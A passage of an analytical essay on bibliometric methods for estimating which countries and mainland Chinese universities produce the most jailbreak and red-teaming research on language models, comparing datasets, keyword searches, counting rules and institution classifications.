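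The share should be possible to find with the ETO tool, which lets users filter groups by country. Someone could raise the Chinese threshold until the language-model group disappeared from the results, but the resulting figure would cover more than jailbreaks.

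## Which papers and conferences enter the count

Nobody seems to have published a count of jailbreak or red-teaming papers by country. Several groups have collected such papers, but they sorted them by topic, method or year. Their collections still show roughly how many papers exist, where they appear, and how much the total depends on the search method.

### Sorting papers with a language model

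*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examines how much AI safety research deals with racism. It covers 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics. A language model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or other, based on its title and abstract. A second model then rechecked the safety and ethics papers, removed those that mentioned the subject only in passing, and assigned each of the rest a narrower topic.

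This left 2,182 safety papers, of which 422 were on red-teaming, or 0.6% of everything the ten conferences accepted. Another 127 were on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand hostile inputs) and 124 on safeguards. Adding these two categories, which probably include many defences against jailbreaks, brings the total to 673. None of these numbers is a count of jailbreak papers, because some red-teaming has nothing to do with refusals, and some papers on jailbreak defences may be among the 398 on alignment training.

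A public dataset built in much the same way covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, and is probably the best available denominator for machine-learning conferences. It contains 2,328 safety papers, including 286 on red-teaming, 298 on adversarial robustness and 199 on safeguards. Adding adversarial robustness and safeguards to red-teaming raises the count from 286 papers to 783, an increase of about 174%, compared with about 60% in Silva's data.

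The size of that difference is surprising because the two projects used similar categories and models from the same family. The three-conference dataset covers fewer conferences but has more than twice as many papers on adversarial robustness, partly because it includes 2026. The models probably also separated adversarial robustness from red-teaming differently, so the three categories together are a safer starting point for a count than red-teaming alone.

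Both projects found very fast growth in safety papers:

| Year | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Silva's ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 101 | 160 |
| 2024 | 370 | 580 |
| 2025 | 744 | 1,282 |
| 2026 | 999 (without NeurIPS) | not covered |

Three quarters of the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS appeared in 2025 or 2026. ETO's safety figures stop at 2024, so they miss most of this growth.

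Neither project has the data to calculate the Chinese share. Silva recorded each paper's topic, methods and the harms it mentioned, but not its authors' affiliations. The three-conference dataset includes a search for affiliations, but only for a chosen list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. About 600 of the safety papers have a link to one of them. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. A paper written entirely at Zhejiang University or the University of Michigan would normally show no link. In 2026, 804 of the 954 papers whose text was available had no link to the list, so the dataset doesn't show where they were written.

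The classifications also contain errors. When Silva ran a model from a different family on a sample, the two models agreed 85% of the time both on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper and on its broad topic. Such errors would make the total less certain, but they would distort a country's share only if the models misclassified its papers more often than other countries' papers.

The definition of safety research affects the count more than these errors do. Silva compared the results with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had selected papers by keyword and then had a language model classify them. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research, only 27% were in Silva's safety class. Most of the others were in Silva's reliability or general class, partly because Roytburg and Miller included work on robustness and uncertainty in models of every kind. ETO's definition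 is similarly broad.

### Searching by keyword

The study closest to the subject is Singh and Gupta (2026), *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, from the University of Delhi. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for work published from 2021 to 2025. A paper had to mention large language models, at least one of eight terms for attacks or leaks, and "security", "vulnerability" or "vulnerabilities". The eight terms included "jailbreak", "prompt injection" (slipping instructions into text that a model will read) and "membership inference" (working out whether a model's training data contained a particular item). The search returned 475 records, or 410 without duplicates.

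This search missed any jailbreak paper that discussed "safety" or "alignment" but never used the word "security" or "vulnerability". Such papers must be common at machine-learning conferences. The search could also include irrelevant papers, because one of its eight terms, "data leakage", can mean either that a model reveals private data or that test questions have slipped into its training data. A paper on finding software bugs could mention the second kind and be counted among the 410. Singh and Gupta did not screen the papers by hand, and they acknowledge that some may not be mainly about security.

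Two other groups read the papers they found and discarded most of them. For *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Xu and colleagues retrieved 586 studies with a search that also included "jailbreak", and removed 478. They then followed references to 20 relevant papers that the search had missed, for a total of 128. For *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues started with more than 1,000 papers from security and software-engineering conferences and kept 72. Both groups had stricter criteria than Singh and Gupta, so their rejection rates don't apply directly to Singh and Gupta's results, but an unscreened keyword search is a poor basis for estimating a country's share of research on a small topic.

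Xia and colleagues avoided keywords in their study of language-model papers because a relevant paper may contain none of the expected words, and because the right words are hard to list in advance for a field that changes so fast.

The Delhi collection also draws on an unusual mix of sources. The largest, with 34 papers, is *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, a book series that publishes the proceedings of many conferences. ACL's proceedings have 24 papers, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, NeurIPS and the journal *IEEE Access* have 10 each. ICLR, ICML and the four leading security conferences are not among the eight largest sources. The databases may be part of the reason, since Scopus held only a small part of ICLR 2025 when Sallan used it.

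### A strangely low rate of collaboration

Singh and Gupta report that 4.878% of the papers they examined had authors from more than one country. EURECOM reports that roughly half of the papers at the four leading security conferences in 2022 did.

Missing affiliations could explain much of the gap. The reported rate is exactly 20 papers out of 410, so the denominator must include every record, even those that don't list the authors' countries and so can't be counted as international. A true international rate of 25% would be reported as 4.9% if only about a fifth of the records had usable country data, as would a true rate of 10% if about half did.

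Singh and Gupta say that some records in their merged data lacked keywords or digital identifiers, and that the lists of cited works were missing altogether. They don't mention affiliations, so this explanation is only a guess. Some of the gap may also be real, because papers in less selective conference series probably have authors in several countries less often than papers at leading security conferences.

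*Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research*, a 2026 study, reports that Chinese institutions appear on 45% of software engineering papers that use language models and American ones on 32%. At least one of the two appears on 73.9%, so about 3% must have both. It would be odd if papers shared by China and the United States alone made up 3% there, while those shared by any pair of countries made up less than 5% of the Delhi data. Until someone checks the affiliations, a country ranking from those 410 records would be of little use.

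### The same subject, a different leader

In counts of research on language models in general, the choice of source can change which country comes first. Xia and colleagues found that the United States ranked first and China second at leading computer science conferences in every year from 2019 to 2024. They counted Hong Kong separately, and it had risen to fourth by 2024. *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (2023) used Web of Science and found 1,828 papers from China and 1,344 from the United States. ETO's much larger collection also puts China first.

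The contrast is even sharper in security, where American researchers appeared on a much larger share of papers at the selective conferences than in the field as a whole. ETO found an American author on only 17% of cybersecurity articles. At the four leading conferences, EURECOM found American researchers on roughly 70% of the papers in 2022, although that proportion was falling and China's was growing fast. Both sources count a paper once for each country represented on it, so the counting rule can't explain the fourfold difference.

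China had the most affiliations at ICLR in 2026, and ICLR is also selective, so selective conferences do not always favour the United States. The ranking by Xia and colleagues ends in 2024, when the two countries were almost level on first authors at ACL, and China may well have moved ahead since.

Shares within a single field can also vary by topic. In software engineering, China's share was 39% and the American share 36% among papers that did not use language models, compared with 45% and 32% among papers that did. This gives some support to the idea that Chinese researchers have taken up language models faster than American ones, but it doesn't show whether they have also taken up jailbreak research faster.

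### How the mix of conferences changes the result

Suppose someone did count jailbreak papers at every type of conference. A country's overall share would be

$$
S = \sum_v w_v s_v
$$

where *w<sub>v</sub>* is the proportion of all jailbreak papers that appear at conferences of type *v*, and *s<sub>v</sub>* is the country's share of the jailbreak papers there.

The shares below are invented. The language processing and machine learning shares are close to the figures for ACL 2025 and ICLR 2026. The security shares are a guess that allows for some decline from the American share in 2022.

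| Type of conference | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 50% | 20% |
| Machine learning | 40% | 30% |
| Security | 20% | 60% |

If 50% of jailbreak papers came from language processing, 40% from machine learning and 10% from security, China would have 43% of the total and the United States 28%. If 40% came from security and only 20% from language processing, the United States would lead by 40% to 34%. With machine learning held at 40%, the United States would overtake China when security's share reached about 31%.

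The real proportion seems to be lower than that. Evertz and colleagues looked for every paper mainly about language models at four security and four software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They list 24 on the security of the models and 14 on the safety of generative AI. Most of the rest use language models for other tasks, such as finding flaws in code. Silva found 740 safety papers from the same two years at the other ten conferences. If the topics were divided as they were over the whole period, about 140 of these were on red-teaming, or about 230 if adversarial robustness and safeguards are included. The 38 security and safety papers that Evertz and colleagues list would then be between 14% and 21% of the combined total, and not all of them are about jailbreaks.

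Security's share has probably grown since then. According to the NDSS Symposium (2025), the security of machine learning, AI and language models was the largest topic among both its accepted and rejected papers that year. But security conferences are small: NDSS accepted 265 papers in 2026, while NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 in its main track in 2025. Even if security researchers became twice as interested in jailbreaks as machine-learning researchers, they would have trouble supplying a third of the papers. The security conferences are therefore a weak basis for the view that the United States is ahead.

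### Findings, workshops and preprints

Silva counted only main-track papers, which leaves out much of the published research on language processing. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of false references, reports that ACL 2025 had 1,699 main papers, 1,387 in Findings, and 1,424 in workshops and smaller tracks. Over two years of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, main papers were only 39% of the total.

Including Findings would probably raise China's share, because it would give more weight to language processing, the field where China's lead is widest. In 2025, the three language-processing conferences accounted for 21% of main-track papers across Silva's seven machine-learning and language-processing conferences. With Findings included, they would account for about 33%. The effect could be stronger among jailbreak papers, because language processing probably makes up a larger share of them.

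China's share may also be higher in Findings than in the main conference. Nobody seems to have published separate figures for the two, but at ICLR 2026 China had a larger share of posters than of papers chosen for talks. If ACL followed a similar pattern and China had, for example, 40% of main conference papers and 50% of Findings papers, including Findings would raise its share from 40% to 44.5%.

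The effect of including workshops is harder to predict. A count without them would miss one of the papers that shaped the field, the second most-cited in the Singh and Gupta collection, which Greshake and colleagues presented at a workshop on AI and security. But workshops also accept shorter and less finished work, and many people would leave them out for that reason.

Including preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of formal publication, could affect the count most. Of the 586 studies that Geng and colleagues first retrieved, 252 came from the preprint server arXiv and only 35 from IEEE's digital library. Companies and independent safety groups often release their work as preprints or reports and never send it to a conference. Many of the best-known of these organizations are American, so adding preprints might raise the American share. But Chinese university groups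 also post many preprints, including papers that conferences have turned down. Anyone counting preprints would also have to match each one to its published version to avoid counting the same paper twice.

### Where the data run out

Even the figures for whole conferences are uncertain. The best country figures for language processing, which put 51% of ACL 2025's authors in China, come from a forum post by Joanne (2025), *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation*. It is unclear which papers those authors wrote. The post gives a total of about 20,000 authors, or almost 12 for every main conference paper, so the figure must cover more than the main conference. It could cover main and Findings papers together, at about 6.5 authors each, or it could count each person behind the 8,360 submissions once. The second reading is plausible because the post's other figures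 on authors concern how many papers they submitted.

If it is right, 51% is China's share of the people who submitted papers to ACL, and China's share of accepted papers could be higher or lower. A switch from counting accepted papers in 2024 to counting submissions in 2025 might also explain some of the sudden jump in China's share of first authors.

Other sources don't settle the matter. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, has no data in the country and institution summary of its *ACL 2025 Venue Overview*. The site's country charts for ACL rely on affiliations extracted by software and leave missing or ambiguous ones blank.

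| Venue | Papers by topic | Authors by country |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, NeurIPS | Yes | Whole conference only |
| ICML | Yes | No usable figures |
| ACL | Yes, main papers | Whole conference, with an unclear base |
| EMNLP, NAACL | Yes, main papers | No usable figures |
| NDSS | Partly | Listed paper by paper, but not added up |
| USENIX Security, ACM CCS, IEEE S&P | Partly, to 2024 | Combined figures to 2022 |
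| Findings and workshops | No | No usable figures |
| Preprints | Partly | No usable figures |

Filling the gap at ICML would take some work. A dataset of its 2026 papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes authors, abstracts and subject headings, but not affiliations. The subject headings would not be enough to find jailbreak papers either. The safety heading includes a paper on detecting AI-generated images, while an alignment paper that its authors tagged "AI Safety" is listed under large language models.

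Xia and colleagues filled such a gap by taking affiliations from OpenAlex where it had them, using a small language model to read the first page of the remaining papers, and looking up by hand whatever the model could not identify. Nobody seems to have done this for the papers that Silva classified or for those in the three-conference dataset.

NDSS would be the easiest conference to start with, because the NDSS Symposium (2026) prints every author's affiliation in its list of accepted papers. The first paper listed is about jailbreaks. Four of its eight authors are at Zhejiang University, three are at the Chinese company Alibaba and one is at the University of Chicago. One person could probably go through all 265 papers in a day or two, but the result would cover only one small conference.

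## How credit is divided among authors

The jailbreak paper at the top of the NDSS list has eight authors at three institutions, and four of the eight are at Zhejiang University. If each author has only one affiliation, Zhejiang gets credit for one paper under whole counting, half a paper under author fractions and a third under institution fractions. The University of Chicago, with one author, gets an eighth of the paper under author fractions and a third under institution fractions. People disagree about which of Zhejiang's three figures is its share of the research.

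### Participating, contributing and leading

In *A categorization of arguments for counting methods for publication and citation indicators*, Gauffriau (2017) collected the reasons bibliometric researchers gave for their counting rules in 32 studies from 2016 and three older ones. Many of the reasons concerned what the count was supposed to measure. Researchers defended whole counting as a measure of participation, fractional counting as a measure of contribution, and counts of first, last or corresponding authors as a measure of the role a country or institution played.

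In practice, studies don't always follow these pairings. Gauffriau also found that some studies used whole counting to measure contribution, and that studies of "production" or "output" used either rule. A claim that mainland universities produce the most jailbreak papers could therefore be based on either rule.

Whole counting also has practical advantages. A search for Denmark in one of the large publication databases returns every paper with at least one Danish address, so the number of results is already a whole count. Fractional counting requires the full list of addresses for every paper, and dividing credit by author also requires matching each author to an address. Whole counting also matches how researchers count their own work, since someone with ten joint papers on a CV would count them as ten, not three and a half. That is a reasonable argument for using whole counts for individuals,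 but it doesn't apply to countries.

Critics of fractional counting usually complain that it discourages collaboration, because each partner a university adds reduces its own credit. This matters much less for a count of jailbreak papers already written than for a count that a government uses to allocate funding.

Whole counting is better for measuring how often mainland universities are involved in jailbreak research. Author fractions are closer to what most people probably mean by "produce", because a university with one of a paper's eight authors gets much less credit than a university with all eight.

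### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

Under whole counting, a paper with authors in two countries counts once for each country but only once in the total. Sallan's count of 504 ICLR 2025 papers produced 780 paper-country pairs, so the national shares add up to 155%.

Dividing by 780 instead of 504 would make the shares add up to 100%. A country on half of the papers would then have a share of 32%.

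The term "full counting" also covers two rules. Gauffriau distinguishes whole counting, in which a country gets one credit per paper, from complete counting, in which it gets one credit for each of its authors or institutions on the paper. A paper by Tsinghua, Peking University and Stanford is worth one credit to China under whole counting by country and two under complete counting by institution. Lopushanskyy's viral chart of ICLR 2026 uses whole counting for each institution, but adding up the institutions' credits by country gives a complete count. The ACL 2025 figures that count authors are also complete counts.

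An advantage of complete counts is that they can be added together. According to Xin, some social media users added Hong Kong's 7.7% at ICLR to the mainland's 44% and concluded that China had contributed more than half of all the papers. The sum is correct for institution appearances among the top 50, but it is not a share of papers, because it counts a joint paper from Tsinghua and a Hong Kong university twice.

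When credit is divided equally among countries, a country's share can depend on how other places are grouped. If a paper has authors in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States, the United States gets a third of the credit if Hong Kong is counted separately, but half if it is counted as part of China. Author fractions avoid this problem, because merging two places only adds their credits together.

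Waltman and van Eck's main argument for fractional counting is that full counting cannot give properly normalised citation results. To compare fields fairly, bibliometric researchers often divide a paper's citations by the average for its field, so that the world average is 1. If two countries each wrote one paper alone, scoring 0.5, and one paper together, scoring 2, and these were the world's only papers, the world average would be 1. Full counting would give each country an average of 1.25, the mean of 0.5 and 2, so both would be above the world average. Crediting half the joint paper to each country would give both an average of exactly 1.

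The same effect applies to ETO's citation figures for AI safety research, which use whole counting. A highly cited paper by American and Chinese authors raises both countries' averages. This can make the two countries look more alike than their separate work would, though it doesn't create a lead for either.

### Who led the work

First-author counting avoids fractions by crediting the whole paper to one place. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) defends the first author as an indicator of intellectual leadership, on the grounds that author order reflects contribution in the overwhelming majority of publications. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the experiments and writing, often a doctoral student, and the last author is usually the supervisor. If "leading" means providing the idea and the funding, the first author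 may be the wrong person to count. Many papers also name two or more equal first authors, and a simple count credits only the one listed first.

The argument for crediting the corresponding author is that the role indicates which group led the work. *Statistical relationships between corresponding authorship, international co-authorship and citation impact* (2020) describes an earlier proposal that treats the corresponding author's research group or institution as the leader, which suits a count of universities. However, *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* warns that the role may reflect administrative duties or an institution's publishing arrangements. Many conference papers also name no corresponding author, and others name several. If Chinese groups name a corresponding author more often than American groups do, a count that leaves out papers without one will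 exaggerate China's share.

The two rules should usually agree. According to *Characterizing Research Leadership on Geographical Weighted Collaboration Network* (2020), the first and corresponding authors belong to the same organisation in most cases. Some exceptions matter here, such as papers that students from mainland universities write while visiting American laboratories.

Other counting methods are compromises that give every author some credit but more to those near the front of the list. Of the 32 methods in Gauffriau's review, 20 divide a single credit according to an author's position. In harmonic counting, for example, the second author gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. For the opening section's hypothetical four-author paper, this would raise the mainland universities' credit from 0.375 to 0.60 and lower Carnegie Mellon's from 0.25 to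 0.12. Harmonic counting gives the last author the least credit, so it suits this field poorly because the last author often runs the group.

Statements in which authors describe who did what are a more direct way to identify a paper's leaders. *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (2024) applied a machine-learning model based on such statements to nearly six million papers written jointly by researchers from two of 13 regions. The share of leaders on joint Chinese-American papers who worked in China rose from about 30% in 2010 to 45% in 2023. These figures cover all of science, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreak papers, but they suggest that a whole count still slightly overstates China's role in papers it writes with Americans.

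The choice between whole and leadership counting would probably have little effect on the totals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 jailbreak papers have both Chinese and American authors. Whole counting credits each country with all 100, so the joint papers don't change the gap between them. A leadership rule that divides them 45 to 55 moves the gap by 10 papers, or one percentage point. The choice would matter much only if joint papers were very common or if one of the two countries worked much more often as a junior partner to third countries.

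### ICLR 2026 under three rules

Lopushanskyy's data set best illustrates how much the credit rule can matter at a conference that publishes jailbreak papers. It ranks institutions by whole, first-author and fractional counting. Lopushanskyy's program read the affiliations in the title blocks of 5,356 papers, and used the authors' OpenReview profiles when it could not parse a title block. The data set's page gives the failure rate as 4% in one place and 6% in another, which would be about 210 or 320 papers. Either is too few to change each country's share much.

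The top of the ranking changes little between the first two rules, and Tsinghua is first under both. Xin reported that Zhejiang University overtakes Shanghai Jiao Tong University for second place under first-author counting, and Peking University stays fourth.

Under first-author counting, Tsinghua's total falls from 332 papers to 174, so the first author was affiliated elsewhere on almost half of the papers that list Tsinghua. Some fall is inevitable, because an average ICLR paper lists more than two institutions and has only one first author. Based on the totals SuanNi reported, the average institution would keep about 43% of its papers. Tsinghua keeps 52%, so it leads a larger share of its papers than is typical.

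Under the third rule, which divides credit among the institutions on each paper, Xin reported that mainland China has 28.1% of the total and the United States has 28.3%. The ratio of Chinese to American credit drops from about 1.38 in the whole count of the top 50 institutions to 0.99, probably because Chinese papers list more institutions. A paper by three mainland universities adds three appearances to China's total in the viral chart, but only one paper's worth of credit under the fractional rule.

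Fractional counting weakens the ICLR-based case that China leads in jailbreak papers. Counting by institution appearances, Chinese researchers could work on jailbreaks about a quarter less often than American researchers and still produce as many papers on them. With fractional counting, they would have to work on jailbreaks about equally often. The 28.1% share is also for China as a whole, so mainland universities alone would have less.

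China and the United States together have 76% of the appearances in the top-50 count and about 70% in AI World's count of all institutions, but only 56% of the fractional credit. If the fractional figures cover the whole conference, the rest of the world earned the other 44%, and its papers would have to name fewer than two institutions on average, compared with nearly three for Chinese and American papers. That is possible, but the missing countries that Sallan pointed out in Lopushanskyy's data probably explain part of the difference. The fractional percentages might instead be the top 50 institutions' credit divided by the total number of papers, in which case the other 44% would include smaller Chinese and American universities.

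The two countries appear level on this measure. The difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to about 11 papers, and identifying the missing countries could easily eliminate it.

Dividing credit by author might separate China and the United States again. The fractional rule used here gives each institution on a paper equal credit, which Waltman and van Eck consider inferior to dividing by author. On the NDSS paper, the two Chinese institutions get two thirds of the credit by institution but seven eighths by author. Dividing by author would put China ahead if many ICLR papers have a large Chinese team and one American co-author, but would put the United States ahead if it is more common for one Chinese researcher to join a large American team. Fractional counting does not always favour the United States, since Hung's study of all AI publications divided credit by author and found that China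 had three times the American share.

### Title blocks and profiles

Counts from OpenReview profiles go wrong when authors change jobs after writing a paper. The errors are unlikely to cancel out, because doctoral students write much of the research at these conferences and leave their universities when they finish. Suppose 100 authors wrote their papers at mainland universities, and six have since moved to Chinese companies and four to the United States. A count from profiles would credit mainland universities with 90 authors, China as a whole with 96, and the United States with four who did the work in China. Profiles therefore probably understate universities in general, and distort a count of mainland universities more than a count of China.

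Second jobs also complicate the count. At NeurIPS 2025, Praas and colleagues could count both a university and a company for the same author, and they noticed a growing number of authors with two affiliations. A professor with a part-time company post would add both institutions to the count, even if the paper names only the university.

For ICLR 2026, AI World took affiliations from papers' title blocks instead of author profiles, which improves its newer figures but makes them harder to compare with those for NeurIPS 2025. If Chinese universities had a larger share at ICLR than at NeurIPS, part of the difference could come from graduates whom the NeurIPS analysis counted under their new employers and the ICLR analysis counted under their old universities. In both analyses, China led on posters and the United States led on papers chosen for talks, so job changes are unlikely to explain that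 pattern.

Title blocks also have weaknesses. Authors can list a new employer in the final version of a paper, interns may name the company, the university or both, and software has to extract the text from many layouts. But these mistakes affect individual papers and do not increase after publication, while a profile becomes less reliable every year. That would matter for a count of jailbreak papers going back to 2023.

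### AI bias research, counted both ways

In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on bias in AI systems, a subfield of AI safety in the broad sense that ETO uses. Nearly all the papers were published since 2015. The researchers counted both the papers with any author in a given country and those with a first author there.

| Country | Papers with any author | Papers with the first author | Proportion kept |
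|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 389 | 337 | 87% |
| United Kingdom | 79 | 47 | 59% |
| China | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| Germany | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| Italy | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| India | 25 | 20 | 80% |

The counting rule affects some countries much more than others. Britain is ahead of China under whole counting but behind it under first-author counting, because British researchers more often join papers that somebody else leads. The American lead over China hardly changes, at 6.5 to one under whole counting and 6.6 to one under first-author counting. Only 13 papers have authors in both China and the United States.

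Percentages for the separate topics are harder to compare. In research on general fairness, the American share is 55.4% for all authors and 58.3% for first authors. A country cannot gain papers when only first authors count, so the two percentages must have different denominators. The all-author figure probably divides by the sum of all the countries' counts, as in the ICLR example where 504 papers became 780. The drop in China's share of papers on language models, from 19.1% to 17.2%, has the same problem.

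In these data, China's share depends far more on the subject than on whether all authors or only first authors are counted. The share is 19.1% for bias in language models but only 1.5% for general fairness, and counting only first authors changes neither figure by more than about two points. This gives some support to the idea that work on language models attracts Chinese researchers even within a subfield that mostly does not, though bias and jailbreaks are different problems.

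Shrestha and colleagues also compared institutions. For papers on language models, Google and Tsinghua had the most author affiliations, at 15.2% and 14.3% of the leading institutions' total. The University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had the most first authors, and Renmin University of China was also among the top contributors at 8.1%. The counts appear too small to show that Renmin leads research while Tsinghua only takes part. The first-author percentages fit six, five, four and three papers out of 37, and the affiliation percentages fit 16 and 15 affiliations out of 105. One paper with many Tsinghua authors could have produced most of that university's total.

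First authorship is more concentrated among institutions than authorship in general, although the researchers' wider conclusion is the opposite. They used the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when every institution has the same amount to 1 when one institution has everything. It was 0.59 for all authors, across 703 institutions, and 0.39 for first authors, across 369. The second figure leaves out the 334 institutions that had no first authors, and including them as zeros raises it to about 0.68. A similar mistake would be easy to make with jailbreak papers, because many universities will have contributed an author or two without leading a paper.

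First-author counting widened the gap between China and the United States much more at ACL 2025, where China had 2.7 times as many authors as the United States but 3.7 times as many first authors. The ACL figures may cover submissions as well as accepted papers, and they count people, so they don't directly contradict the bias study. But they make it hard to argue that first-author counting generally favours the United States.

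### One paper under six rules

Dividing credit for a single paper can require many decisions. The bias study's title block lists five authors. Three work only at a research centre in Nepal. The fourth is affiliated with a university and a private laboratory in India, and the fifth divides their time between the Nepalese centre and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first and last authors are both corresponding authors.

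| Rule | Nepal | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First author | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corresponding authors, divided equally | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Author fractions | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Institution fractions | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Country fractions | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Institution fractions give India half of the paper because one author listed two employers. Author fractions give India a fifth, which seems much fairer. The paper is only an illustration and isn't evidence about the average paper, but Chinese researchers with posts at both a university and a state laboratory would have the same effect on a count of jailbreak papers.

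The corresponding-author rule is written for papers with one corresponding author, but this paper has two. The corresponding-author row therefore divides the credit between them, which gives the United States a quarter of the paper. It would get nothing if only the first corresponding author were counted.

Someone counting jailbreak papers could choose among these rules after collecting the data. A table with one row for each author, listing the author's position, every printed affiliation and any mark for corresponding authorship, is enough to calculate all six. Most of the work is reading the title blocks, which is the same under every rule.

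## Which institutions count as mainland universities, and which lead

Every affiliation in such a table also needs a label, because a count of mainland universities excludes all other institutions in China. Most are easy to label, such as Zhejiang University (a university) and Alibaba (a company). But several of the most productive institutions in Chinese AI research are harder to classify, and classifying them differently can change the universities' share at a conference like ICLR by several percentage points.

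### Hong Kong and the joint campuses

Whether to include Hong Kong probably affects the count most. According to Xin, Hong Kong had 7.7% of the top-50 total at ICLR 2026, so including it raises China's share from 44% to about 52%. A count of mainland universities can't include Hong Kong, though a count for China as a whole reasonably could. Separating the two is fairly easy where a database records countries, because Hong Kong has its own code in the international standard for country codes, which Sallan used for ICLR 2025.

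The 7.7% is probably higher than Hong Kong's share of the whole conference. Hong Kong's few research universities are large enough to do well in a top-50 list, whereas the mainland has hundreds of universities, and many of those with papers at ICLR are too small to make the list. Some of the Hong Kong papers also have mainland authors, so under whole counting, adding Hong Kong would raise China's share by even less.

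Some Hong Kong and foreign universities have also set up campuses on the mainland with Chinese partners. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen counts as a mainland university because it grants degrees and is on the mainland. So do the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and New York University Shanghai. Software that matches institutions by name can easily credit their papers to Hong Kong or the United States. These mistakes would usually lower the mainland's total, and some of Hong Kong's 7.7% may come from them. Checking the city in each address would fix most of them, but many title blocks give only the institution's name.

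### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body with about a hundred research institutes. The institutes are not universities, but the academy also runs two universities, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing and the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. Many researchers at the institutes also belong to the Beijing university and list both affiliations on their papers.

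*From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak research, has five authors. Three work at Henan University in Kaifeng, and the other two list both the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Whether those two count as university authors depends on how a count handles dual affiliations.

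| How the two affiliations are classified | Mainland universities' credit, by author fractions |
|---|---|
| Neither counts as a university | 0.6 |
| Only the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences counts | 0.8 |
| Both count | 1 |

The middle row follows the definition of a mainland university most closely. Under whole counting, the classification doesn't affect this paper, because Henan University is also listed on it. Under corresponding-author counting, it does affect it, because the corresponding author is one of the two with a double affiliation. The paper is credited to the institute if only the first address counts, and to a university if any address counts.

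The academy's share also varies by field. It had 206 papers at ICLR 2026, equal to about 4% of the Chinese appearances. In ETO's data on AI safety, it had 494 articles, or 7% of those with a Chinese author. It is unclear whether either figure includes papers that name only the academy's Beijing university. If one does, subtracting the academy from the Chinese total also removes a university's papers.

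### Shanghai AI Lab and companies

*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes Shanghai AI Lab as a government-backed research institution. SuanNi lists it among Chinese companies at ICLR 2026, where it had 130 papers, between Alibaba (137) and ByteDance (124). Neither description makes it a university, so the choice between them affects only how China's non-university output is divided.

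Excluding companies and state laboratories may also remove fewer papers than expected, because universities often work with them. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, describes two such collaborations in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024): a paper by Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI, and another by a Tsinghua group and the company RealAI. Under whole counting, both still count for a mainland university. If 100 Chinese jailbreak papers included 25 with a company author, and 15 of those also had a university author, excluding companies would remove 10 papers.

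Companies with laboratories in several countries are hard to assign to one country, which affects national totals more than university ones. Concordia AI's report includes Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance's Responsible AI team among the leading Chinese groups, although Microsoft is American and the researchers who did the ByteDance team's safety work were in the United States. ETO labels Microsoft as American, so if it assigns countries by company rather than by laboratory, it counts some research done in Beijing towards the American total.

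### What is left of China's total at ICLR

The totals SuanNi reported for ICLR 2026 roughly show the combined effect of these decisions. Each row below removes one more kind of institution.

| Institutions included | Appearances | Share of all appearances |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese institutions | 5,000 | 40% |
| Without companies and Shanghai AI Lab | 3,754 | 30% |
| Also without the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 3,548 | 28% |
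| Also without Hong Kong, if the total includes it | about 2,800 | 22% |

The last row is an estimate that assumes Hong Kong makes up the same share of China's total as it does in the top 50, where it has 7.7 of the 51.7 points, or about 15%. That share is probably too high, for the reason given above, and the original total may not include Hong Kong at all. Mainland universities therefore seem to have between 22% and 28% of the appearances, though these figures probably still include some smaller state institutes.

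The 30% for American institutions includes companies. If companies make up a quarter of the American appearances, as they do of American AI publications in general, about 23% remains. Mainland universities would then be level with American ones on the lowest estimate of their share and about five points ahead on the highest. China's lead is therefore less secure among universities alone than in the comparison between countries, where it is 40% to 30%.

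### Affiliation and nationality

Some of the disagreement about Chinese research arises because some people count researchers by origin, which has little to do with what mainland universities produce. Xin quoted a self-described Silicon Valley entrepreneur who wrote, partly in jest, that AI research is "basically a Chinese racket" if one counts Hong Kong and Singapore as mostly Chinese and adds the many Chinese-American researchers in the United States. That may be a fair comment on who does AI research.

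Counting authors by where they work makes sense for a question about universities, since the university usually provides the salary, the supervision and much of the computing. Finding out which country educates the most jailbreak researchers would instead require knowing where they took their first degrees.

Authors' names don't reliably show where they work. Suppose 40 of 100 jailbreak papers have a first author at a mainland university, and another 25 have a first author with a Chinese name who works elsewhere. A reader skimming the names would put China's share at 65%, even though many of those 25 might never have lived in China. This mistake could explain why some people's estimates of the Chinese share are so high, though nobody seems to have checked.

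### Which universities lead

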